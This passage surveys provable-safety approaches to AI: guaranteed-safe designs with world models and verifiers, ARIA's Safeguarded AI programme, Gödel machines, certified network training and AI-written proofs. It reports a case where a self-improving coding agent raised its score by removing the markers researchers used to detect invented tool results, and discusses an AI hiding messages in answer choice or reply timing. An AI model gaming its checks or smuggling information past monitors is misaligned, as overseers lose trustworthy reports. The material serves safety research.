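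A situation can fit the axioms and still be impossible in reality. If the axioms leave out how fast a refrigerator warms up, nobody can prove from them that the food will stay cold, even though the food may be safe. A missing proof may mean only that the axioms describe the world incompletely, or that nobody has found the proof yet.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give the confidence people expect of aircraft or nuclear plants. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably has a low failure rate, but only while the roads stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below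 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scheme with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier whose verdict includes a number. As in the fuel loop, nothing the AI proposes takes effect without approval, so the AI can be a network that nobody understands. They think that describing the world may often be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

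They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
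| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that also looks inside the system | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Engineers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling a sensor very rigorously and people's reactions more loosely.

The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that something never happens in the model. A proven upper limit on its probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that part of a machine overheats, is weaker but still useful. An estimate that will converge on the right answer if the computation runs for long enough is weaker again, and people may not know how far off it is today. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where people know how much the verifier has left unchecked.

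### A van full of vaccines

Suppose that one of the delivery vans carries vaccines in a cooled box, which must never get warmer than 8°C. Every ten minutes, an AI decides whether to run the cooler or switch it off to save the battery. The world model contains two facts:

- With the cooler off, the box warms by between 0.05 and 0.2°C per minute.
- With the cooler on, the box gets colder.

The first fact gives a range for the rate but no probabilities for the values inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Knightian uncertainty and distinguish it from Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns a probability to every possibility. The rate can change from minute to minute as long as it stays in the range.

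In ten minutes with the cooler off, the box warms by at most 10 × 0.2 = 2°C. The verifier therefore lets the AI switch the cooler off only if the box is at 6°C or below. Like the proof about the fuel tank, this proof uses an invariant. The box starts at 8°C or below. If the cooler runs for the next ten minutes, the box gets no warmer. If the cooler is off, the box was at 6°C or below when the ten minutes began, so it ends them at 8°C or below. So the box never passes 8°C, however many decisions the AI makes and whatever it suggests.

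Suppose the box really warms by 0.08°C per minute. The AI could have switched the cooler off safely at 7.2°C, so the rule wastes some electricity. But the vaccines are still safe, because 0.08 lies inside the range. Researchers call a model like this a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps other things as well.

A range can be true but too wide to be useful. If engineers knew only that the box warms by at most 0.7°C per minute, ten minutes could add 7°C, so the AI could switch the cooler off only when the box was at 1°C or below. Suppose that the vaccines must also stay above 2°C so that they don't freeze. Then the cooler would always have to stay on, the box would eventually get too cold, and the verifier would have to reject every plan.

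A false range is worse. On a hot day the driver leaves the door open, and the box warms by 0.5°C per minute. The AI switches the cooler off at 6°C with the verifier's approval, and ten minutes later the box is at 11°C. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof assumed that the box warms by at most 0.2°C per minute, which is no longer true.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare the model with what happens while the system runs, and a simple, trusted controller to take over if the two differ. In the van, the monitor would detect a rise from 6 to 6.5°C in the first minute, more than the model allows, and hand control to a thermostat that runs the cooler continuously.

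If the cooler can hold the temperature with the door open, the vaccines stay at 6.5°C. If the box still warms by 0.2°C per minute, it passes 8°C in another seven and a half minutes, unless the driver closes the door. So the backup needs its own guarantee, proved from weaker assumptions that still hold when the main model has failed.

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, describes the black-box simplex architecture in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). This arrangement relies more heavily on the backup. The verifier has to prove only that, after the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety, which is much easier than proving that the AI's whole plan is safe.

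Even a good model may be wrong occasionally. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in 1,000. A ten-hour trip includes 60 decisions, so the probability that the vaccines stay cold is at least 94%. For 300 such trips, the minimum probability that they stay cold on every trip falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The real probability may be much higher, because not every error in the model spoils the vaccines. But the same formula is behind Yudkowsky's worry about a billion rewrites. Errors in the model can still add up even if a proof stops errors of reasoning from doing so.

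Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This helps if people use the time to correct the model.

### Two critics and a reply

In a 2024 critique that Ammann quotes and answers, Andrew Dickson argued that all such proofs apply only to simplified representations of the world. Dickson's example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but none that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't disable the computer. According to Dickson, nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, biology or society, and a verifier would also need impossibly detailed data about starting conditions. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous, for example,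 would require simulating a whole human body.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, made the related objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong, and also said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Ammann largely agreed, but answered that the scheme requires proofs about what the AI's outputs do in the world model, not about its parameters.

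Ammann's main reply is that a model must be true but need not be exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and it doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions.

This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for complete rules and data. It answers only part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, since somebody still has to establish that the box can't warm by more than 0.2°C per minute. That is manageable for a cooled box, because engineers can calculate how much heat passes through the walls in the hottest weather the van will be used in. They can also account for the open door, provided they think of it.

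Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good world models must be possible if AI is a serious threat, because an AI needs one to carry out complicated plans reliably. But an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs limits on everything that might happen. People may also be unable to read or check an AI's model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Testers, for example, assume that the future will resemble the tests, often without saying so. However, a test on a real road includes things that nobody thought to write down. A month of deliveries would probably reveal that drivers leave doors open, while the proof covers rates of warming that didn't occur during the test. The two methods catch different mistakes, and Dalrymple and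 colleagues themselves recommend using both.

In a reply to Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the scheme "vaporware", doubted that anyone could find limits that were both true and tight enough to be useful, and remarked that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The last remark is wrong about conditional guarantees. If the vaccines are safe as long as the box warms by at most 0.2°C per minute, there is good reason to measure how fast it warms. But the remark is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", which doesn't suggest any conditions.

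### What to prove about DNA

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both used DNA synthesis machines as an example of an impossible promise, because such machines could help someone make a deadly virus. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and thought this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann suggested proving something narrower. A computer would check every protein encoded by a virus's genes against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The check is stricter than safety requires, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only human cells, so it would accept a virus that destroyed the wheat harvest. It also requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact.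 Ammann presented it as part of a larger defence against disease, one that is beyond current capabilities.

Omohundro replied in the comments that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and that the machine was never meant to judge DNA itself. The proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. Engineers have a much better chance of proving this, because it is a fact about a machine. But if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will produce it without violating its specification.

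### Machines, grids and people

The reply to the critics is strongest for software and digital hardware, where people designed most of what the model has to describe. Even there, a guarantee can depend on human behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that the missiles could launch only with the right code would have given little assurance against such a launch.

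It is harder to show that a proof applies to physical hardware. Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof. Ammann's answer is to link the proof to the machine with cryptography and to protect the machine against tampering. This requires a trustworthy model of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes how to limit the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical device as a computation.

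Ammann expects the scheme to suit well-understood fields that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. People affect a grid mainly through how many of them do the same thing at once. Suppose each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. If they decide independently, about 10,000 kettles will be on, and almost never more than 10,500. At half-time in a big football match, their decisions are not independent, so engineers need a higher limit. They can still find one, because they know how much power a kettle uses and how many households there are.

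Individual people are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a set of actions a person might take, and requiring the system to be safe for each of them. For the van, this means assuming the driver might open the door at any time, and a stronger cooler might be enough. For a chatbot, it could mean assuming a reader might do anything after reading a message. The verifier would then have to reject every message, just as it rejected every plan when the range for the cooled box was too loose. To approve any message, it would need a limit on what words can get people to do, and nobody has proposed one that is clearly both true and useful.

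One commenter asked Ammann how to produce such a limit. Another, drawing on Ammann's essay, suggested assuming that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits and letting the AI communicate only one bit at a time. To enforce the one-bit limit, the verifier would require a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it couldn't hide a message in its choice of answer. But few problems have a single provable answer, and the second commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. The AI might also pass on information through how long it took to reply.

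Ammann agreed that the scheme is not a promising way to make safe chatbots. This concession leads to Hatfield-Dodds's most damaging point, which is that advocates discuss closed, well-understood fields when arguing that the scheme is feasible, but the dangers of current or near-future AI when arguing that people need it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose uses ranging from translating computer programs to stabilising the climate. Translating programs requires a model that covers a program's inputs and what an attacker can do. Stabilising the climate requires a model of how the climate would respond to deliberate intervention, and people would also have to agree on what counts as a good result.

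*On Controllability of AI* quotes Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. That is reasonable for a van or a grid, but an AI capable enough to discover unknown physical effects by calculation alone might find a way around the model. Ammann explicitly says the scheme is not meant to contain such an AI.

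### The British programme

The main attempt to put the scheme into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, its first director, published the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in February 2024. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within limits set for each use, and to demonstrate the approach in one field by the end of the programme, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). ARIA hoped success would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers.

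The first projects included work on physical systems. A team at the University of Oxford (2025) set out to give the operators of Britain's power grid confidence in AI controllers that learn together. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

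In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do much of what was needed anyway. ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems. It had intended these projects to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than general-purpose chat. But ARIA wrote that AI progress had by then disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

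Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It redirects the £18 million originally meant for machine learning to tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs at large scale. Ammann acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and focuses first on cybersecurity. Controlling physical systems, with a monitor and a backup controller, remains a later aim, but the programme ends in late 2027.

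ARIA changed course because of how quickly AI advanced and how developers released it, so the change isn't evidence that the proofs don't work. But ARIA has put off the most informative test, a proof about a physical system controlled by a powerful AI.

A model can be unusually complete in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, concentrates on attacks that work purely by sending bits through wires, and argues that people could in principle describe every way such an attack might proceed. It excludes tricks played on employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even for these attacks, important parts of the model are missing. For instance, the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically described in hundreds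 of pages of ordinary prose, with ambiguities that emerge only when two versions of the processor behave differently.

Within these boundaries, verified software has a good record. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. More recently, Google DeepMind proved key properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol, though not of the whole app, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

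ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of possible attacks may omit real ones, and that assumptions about trusted parts may fail in use. It therefore plans to pay attackers as well as builders. In each eight-week cycle, three to six teams will spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team will spend a week trying to break it, and the builders will spend the last week reviewing the results. If the checker works, any successful attack must exploit something the specification or the model left out or got wrong, so the attacks will test how much such gaps matter.

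ARIA scheduled the first cycle to start on 1 September 2026. It says on its programme page that it will name the successful teams "in the coming months", and the page lists no results so far.

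## Are provable designs slower or weaker than heuristic ones?

Even if a proof holds in the real world, the provable design may be too slow or too weak. The sceptical argument's fourth premise is that provable designs are computationally inferior to heuristic ones, and there are two main reasons to believe it. First, people can prove least about the methods that work best today, above all large trained networks. Second, an optimiser that takes only provably good steps has to skip good steps that nobody can prove are good.

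Provable designs can have three disadvantages compared with heuristic ones. Somebody has to find the proof, though usually only once. The finished system may run more slowly or have fewer options every time it acts. And a neural network may become less capable if its developers train it to be easy to verify. Dijkstra's route-finding algorithm does well on all three counts, since its proof takes only a few lines and doesn't slow the program down.

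Giving up good steps can also be worthwhile if it avoids harmful ones. Suppose the van planner considers 30 helpful rewrites and 70 harmful ones. Tests approve 25 of the helpful rewrites and 5 of the harmful ones, while proofs approve only 5 rewrites, all helpful. If a helpful rewrite gains one point and a harmful one loses one, the planner gains 20 points with tests and 5 with proofs. But if a harmful rewrite loses ten points, the planner loses 25 points with tests and still gains 5 with proofs. The two methods do equally well when a harmful rewrite loses four points. People who recommend trial and error usually have reversible mistakes in mind, while Yudkowsky was worried about irreversible ones.

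### The fastest provable algorithm

In theory, insisting on proof costs very little speed. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described an algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it. The algorithm divides a computer's time among three jobs:

- It spends 10% of the time going through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program solves the problem within some time limit, the algorithm adds the program and the limit to a list.
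- It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the input it has to deal with.
- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever listed program has the lowest limit so far. It tries 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

Suppose that the best program on the list needs at most t steps. Since each run is twice as long as the one before, the first run that is long enough takes at most 2t steps, and all the runs together take at most 4t. They get 80% of the computer's time, so the total is at most 4t/0.8 = 5t. With the other two jobs included, Hutter's bound is

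total time ≤ 5t + d × (time to calculate the limit) + c,

where c and d depend on the program but not on the input. For example, nobody knows whether two tables of n by n numbers can be multiplied in about n² log n steps. If a program provably does this, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long as that program on very large tables, even if no human has ever thought of it.

The problem is the constant c, which covers the search for the proof. Checking a proof of l bits takes roughly l² steps, but there are almost 2ˡ⁺¹ candidates of that length or shorter. For a proof of only 100 bits, or about 12 typed characters, Hutter's formula gives a c of around 10³⁶ steps. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would need 32 billion years to complete them. Hutter himself called the bounds on c and d "tremendous". The theorem also doesn't help with poorly specified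 problems, so it can't be applied to friendliness until somebody specifies what friendliness is.

Hutter's best-known idea, an ideal agent called AIXI, has a similar problem. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter also designed a version that one could run in principle. That version does at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per decision, but it needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. Joel Veness, Hutter and others later built a practical approximation that learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. It relied on random sampling and a limited class of models, so it lost the guarantee of matching every agent of a given size.

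### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies the same approach to self-improvement. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms describing its hardware, code, environment and utility function. It searches for a rewrite of its code and a proof that making it now has higher expected utility than carrying on as before. When it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

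Carrying on as before includes searching for better rewrites, so if waiting for one would be better than accepting a mediocre rewrite now, the machine can't prove that it should accept, provided that its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber therefore called each rewrite globally optimal. Much like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, the machine can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement by the old one.

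A Gödel machine has to ignore every change that it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber played down this limitation, arguing that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. That reply is weak, because people can try a change and see whether it works.

Schmidhuber also argued, more convincingly, that many of the proofs may be easy. The machine has to prove only that one option is better than another, not exactly how good each is. If it can double the speed of a subroutine, the time saved will almost certainly exceed the short time needed to install the change. Similarly, a robot with an empty fridge to fill half an hour before the shops close can prove that it should leave now without planning every turn of the journey.

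Proofs like these are easy when the axioms already describe what the change will do, but much harder when the effect depends on facts nobody has written down, such as how a trained network will respond to a new tool. The Löbian obstacle also returns if the rewritten machine still acts on proofs, because the original has to trust proofs that its successor has not found yet.

### Tests in place of proofs

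Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered most changes to an AI system impossible in practice to prove beneficial, so they built a self-improving system that tests its changes instead. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent reads records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code, but the language model never changes.

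Each new version first gets 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best versions get 200 in total. Every version that can still edit code stays in an archive, and any archived version may produce the next one.

After 80 rewrites, the agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. A run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by 2026 standards, but the gains came entirely from changes to the program around the model. The gains also carried over to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original program and 59.5% with the best new one.

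The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. Nobody could have proved in advance that these two steps would lead to a better agent, and even a rule requiring a higher test score at every step would have rejected them. This is good evidence that a self-improving system can miss improvements if it accepts only provable steps.

However, Zhang and colleagues warned that if their benchmarks leave out safety, repeated rewrites could make a system increasingly misaligned. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, described a small example in which researchers asked the system to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had not used. One version got a high score by removing the markers researchers used to detect invented results.

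Most later work has also used tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores each version by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to what a Gödel machine would try to prove, since a version that performs badly now may lead to better ones later. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that some newer systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not fully do.

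### A limited risk of bad rewrites

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, proposed a compromise between proofs and ordinary tests. Their system accepts a change only if fresh test results would be very unlikely had the change not been an improvement. It also limits the total risk over all rewrites. If the limit is 5%, attempt number k can have an error risk of

5% / (k(k + 1)),

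which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. However many attempts there are, these risks never add up to more than 5%. This avoids Yudkowsky's problem of accumulating risk by making the risk shrink fast enough.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program repeatedly adjusted a method for calculating areas under curves. With quick tests alone, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the statistical rule, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the rule required 8.9 times as many test comparisons. Testing every change at the usual 5% level also produced no errors and required slightly less testing than the rule. When the calculations had to be more accurate, the quick tests made no mistakes, and the rule gave the same result with about three times as much testing. In another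 simulation, the stricter statistical rule accepted 5.0 helpful changes per run, compared with 5.4 for the 5% test.

The number of comparisons the rule needs grows slowly with the number of rewrites. If a change raises the average score by one percentage point, then by Wu and colleagues' formula about 240,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting it on the first attempt, and about 1.3 million are enough on the billionth. So a billion rewrites don't by themselves make statistical control infeasible.

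But the guarantee applies to the score, and it holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases that matter and the system cannot rewrite its own evaluator. Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI whose only goal was to produce smiles could have passed every comparison while it was still weak.

### What certified training costs

Image recognition is the field where researchers have most carefully measured how much performance trained networks lose when they are made provable. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes. A verifier tries to prove that a network will still classify a photo correctly if every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by up to 2, or in a harder test by up to 8.

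A fast way to prove that a network's answer is right is to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit can take, one layer at a time. The resulting ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units always hold the same number, between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the two ranges alone give a difference of anywhere from −1 to 1. Errors like this build up over the layers. In certified training, developers adjust the network until this method can often prove its answer right despite these errors, which restricts what the network can learn.

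In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained "teacher" networks to resist attacks, without trying to make that resistance provable. They then trained "student" networks of the same size and structure to imitate the teachers and be easy to verify.

| Largest change to a colour value | Network | Correct on the original photos | Correct under strong attack | Provably correct |
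|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| 2 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| 8 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The teachers' zeros reflect the limits of the verifier, which failed to prove anything about the first ten photos it tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The teachers may well be robust on many photos, even if no one can prove it.

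On ordinary photos, the students lost 9 percentage points in the easier test and 20 in the harder one, but under attack they lost only 4 and 5. So someone who expects attackers gives up much less performance for provability than someone who expects only ordinary photos.

In the harder test, a different kind of network called SortNet beat the student on both measures. It was right on 54.8% of the original photos and provably right on 40.4%. Its design ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to an input, whatever the training data. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the undisputed leaders in the harder test. In the easier test, though, SortNet trailed the student by 8 points on provable accuracy and by more than 11 on the original photos. At least some of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend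 on the choice of architecture, and researchers may find better ones.

All these proofs show only that small changes to particular photos won't change the network's correct answers, not that it can recognise cats in general.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, when researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists test problems for networks with up to 138 million parameters. But some of the problems for the largest network involved changes to a single pixel, and a problem can be listed even if no tool solved it.

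Transformers are harder to verify. The researchers who supplied one of the competition's benchmarks shrank its two image-recognising transformers to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification easier. Large language models have billions of parameters. The two small transformers classified only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 photos correctly.

The verifiers are also complicated programs that can make mistakes. Several tools in the competition gave incorrect results or failed to give a valid example of a violation they claimed. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds, so that people would no longer have to trust the tool.

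For language models, work on provable designs has only reached individual layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a model's internal workings. These networks are meant to behave like part of the model while having features that people can label. In one example, the labels would show a safety auditor that a request was about growing a pathogen. Replacing a word with a synonym changed the main labels to ones about workplace culture.

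Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far such a substitute could differ from one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, when the input changed slightly. Training the substitute to be verifiable reduced one of these limits by about 90%. But existing verifiers could not handle the whole model, so each proof covered only one layer, for a set of inputs the researchers had estimated separately.

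They also found that changing a single word to a synonym altered the model's own prediction of the next word 21% of the time. In those cases the model isn't robust, so no verifier could prove that it is.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

A proof can be much shorter if people understand how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all.

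The researchers found that the networks give far more attention to larger numbers and then copy whichever number gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They used this to write proofs that require checking far fewer cases, and assumed the worst about anything they couldn't explain.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven minimum accuracy, on average |
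|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the proven accuracy is less than five points lower. This is encouraging because the researchers didn't have to make the networks less capable. The third proof takes even less computation, but the proven accuracy is much lower because the explanation is incomplete.

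Gross and colleagues identified a major obstacle to scaling up proofs about neural networks, which is small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. A proof that can't rule out every error pointing the same way has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads the others by 5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof will fail.

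Researchers have since extended the approach to networks that do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) and to related mathematical operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

### Verified software can be fast

Verified conventional software has a much better record. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. But when its developers published the result in 2009, seL4 passed messages between programs about as quickly as comparable unverified systems. The developers had to leave things out to make the proof manageable, and the verified version ran on only one processor core.

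CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. In 2009 Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported that the translated programs ran about 7% slower than those from the widely used compiler GCC at its first level of optimisation, and 12% slower than at its second. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs they had found by testing C compilers on random programs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations by the verified part of CompCert.

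Both projects put a lot of work into proofs and lost little speed, so provable software of this kind is not inherently slow. Programmers can state exactly what an operating system or a compiler should do and write it with a proof in mind, but nobody knows how to write a program with the abilities of a large language model this way.

### Heuristic search with a small checker

Builders can also combine a heuristic system with a proof. Suppose that a large network suggests routes for the vans, and the owner wants a guarantee that each route is the quickest. Verifying the network would be hopeless, but a short program can check the routes. Say that a map has a depot, junctions A and B, and a shop, connected by these one-way roads:

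| From | To | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | A | 4 |
| Depot | B | 7 |
| A | B | 2 |
| A | Shop | 9 |
| B | Shop | 3 |

The network outputs a route from the depot through A and B to the shop, which takes 9 minutes. It also labels the depot 0, A 4, B 6 and the shop 9. The checker confirms that the label rises along each road by no more than the road's travel time in minutes. For instance, the road from the depot to B takes 7 minutes, and the label rises by only 6. The label rises by 9 in total along any route from the depot to the shop, so every route takes at least 9 minutes and none is faster than the network's.

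The checker examines each road once and needs no information about how the network found the route or the labels. If the network makes a mistake, the checker rejects the answer. CompCert uses a similar method to choose which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory. An unverified heuristic proposes an arrangement, and a verified program checks it.

Only the checker in this design needs a proof, so the network can keep all of its abilities. The vans lose time only when the network fails to supply a valid set of labels and they need a slower backup such as Dijkstra's method. *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, a LessWrong post, raised the worry that even approximately satisfying human values may be computationally hard, but this difficulty would also hold back heuristic designs.

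The design works well for routes because every quickest route has a set of labels that proves it is the quickest. In other problems, a good answer may have no short proof, and the checker would have to reject it. The checker also needs a precise test of what counts as a good answer, which for a friendly AI is the problem of specification again.

### AI has made proofs cheaper

Hutter's algorithm tries proofs blindly, but AI systems can now guess which ones are likely to work. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents, working under a single researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

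In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff completed the machine-checked proof in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

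Software proofs also take less work than they used to. An AI model wrote a compiler proof in about 96 hours, and ARIA is funding tools that would let AI agents write many more proofs. The 20 person-years spent on seL4 are therefore a poor estimate of the effort a similar proof would take today.

If proofs took less work to produce, a system that accepts only provable rewrites would also benefit, because it could prove more of them. In the van planner example, the system could prove 5 helpful rewrites, while 25 helpful and 5 harmful ones passed the tests. If better AI provers raised the number of provable rewrites from 5 to 20, requiring proofs would give better results than testing whenever a harmful rewrite did more damage than a helpful one did good.

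None of this yet proves that a large trained network is safe. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s, but nobody has written an equally precise statement of what a language model should do with every possible text. Researchers can state some properties precisely, such as giving the same answer when a synonym replaces a word, but networks often don't have them. A better prover can't prove that a network has a property it lacks, although it might help developers find the failures and train a network that has the property.

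Even a true statement about a network may have no short proof. Mathematicians look for ideas that cover infinitely many cases at once, and tend to work on theorems where such ideas exist. Training adjusts billions of numbers to improve performance, without favouring values that are easy to reason about. AI provers might soon take over the work that Gross and colleagues did by hand. But if much of a large network's behaviour depends on small effects with no pattern that a proof can use, a proof would still have to check an enormous number of cases or give a guarantee too weak to be useful.

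## Would a provable design lose to its competitors?

A proof of friendliness takes time and may rule out useful methods, so a team that insists on one may lose to teams that don't. Fox and Sotala made this race argument in 2013. One careless team is enough to create the risk. If 20 teams decide independently and each has a 95% chance of waiting for a proof, the chance that all of them wait is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

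But an AI disaster would hurt the careless team too, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why a team would choose to run the risk.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how careful competing teams would choose to be. Their model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
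- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
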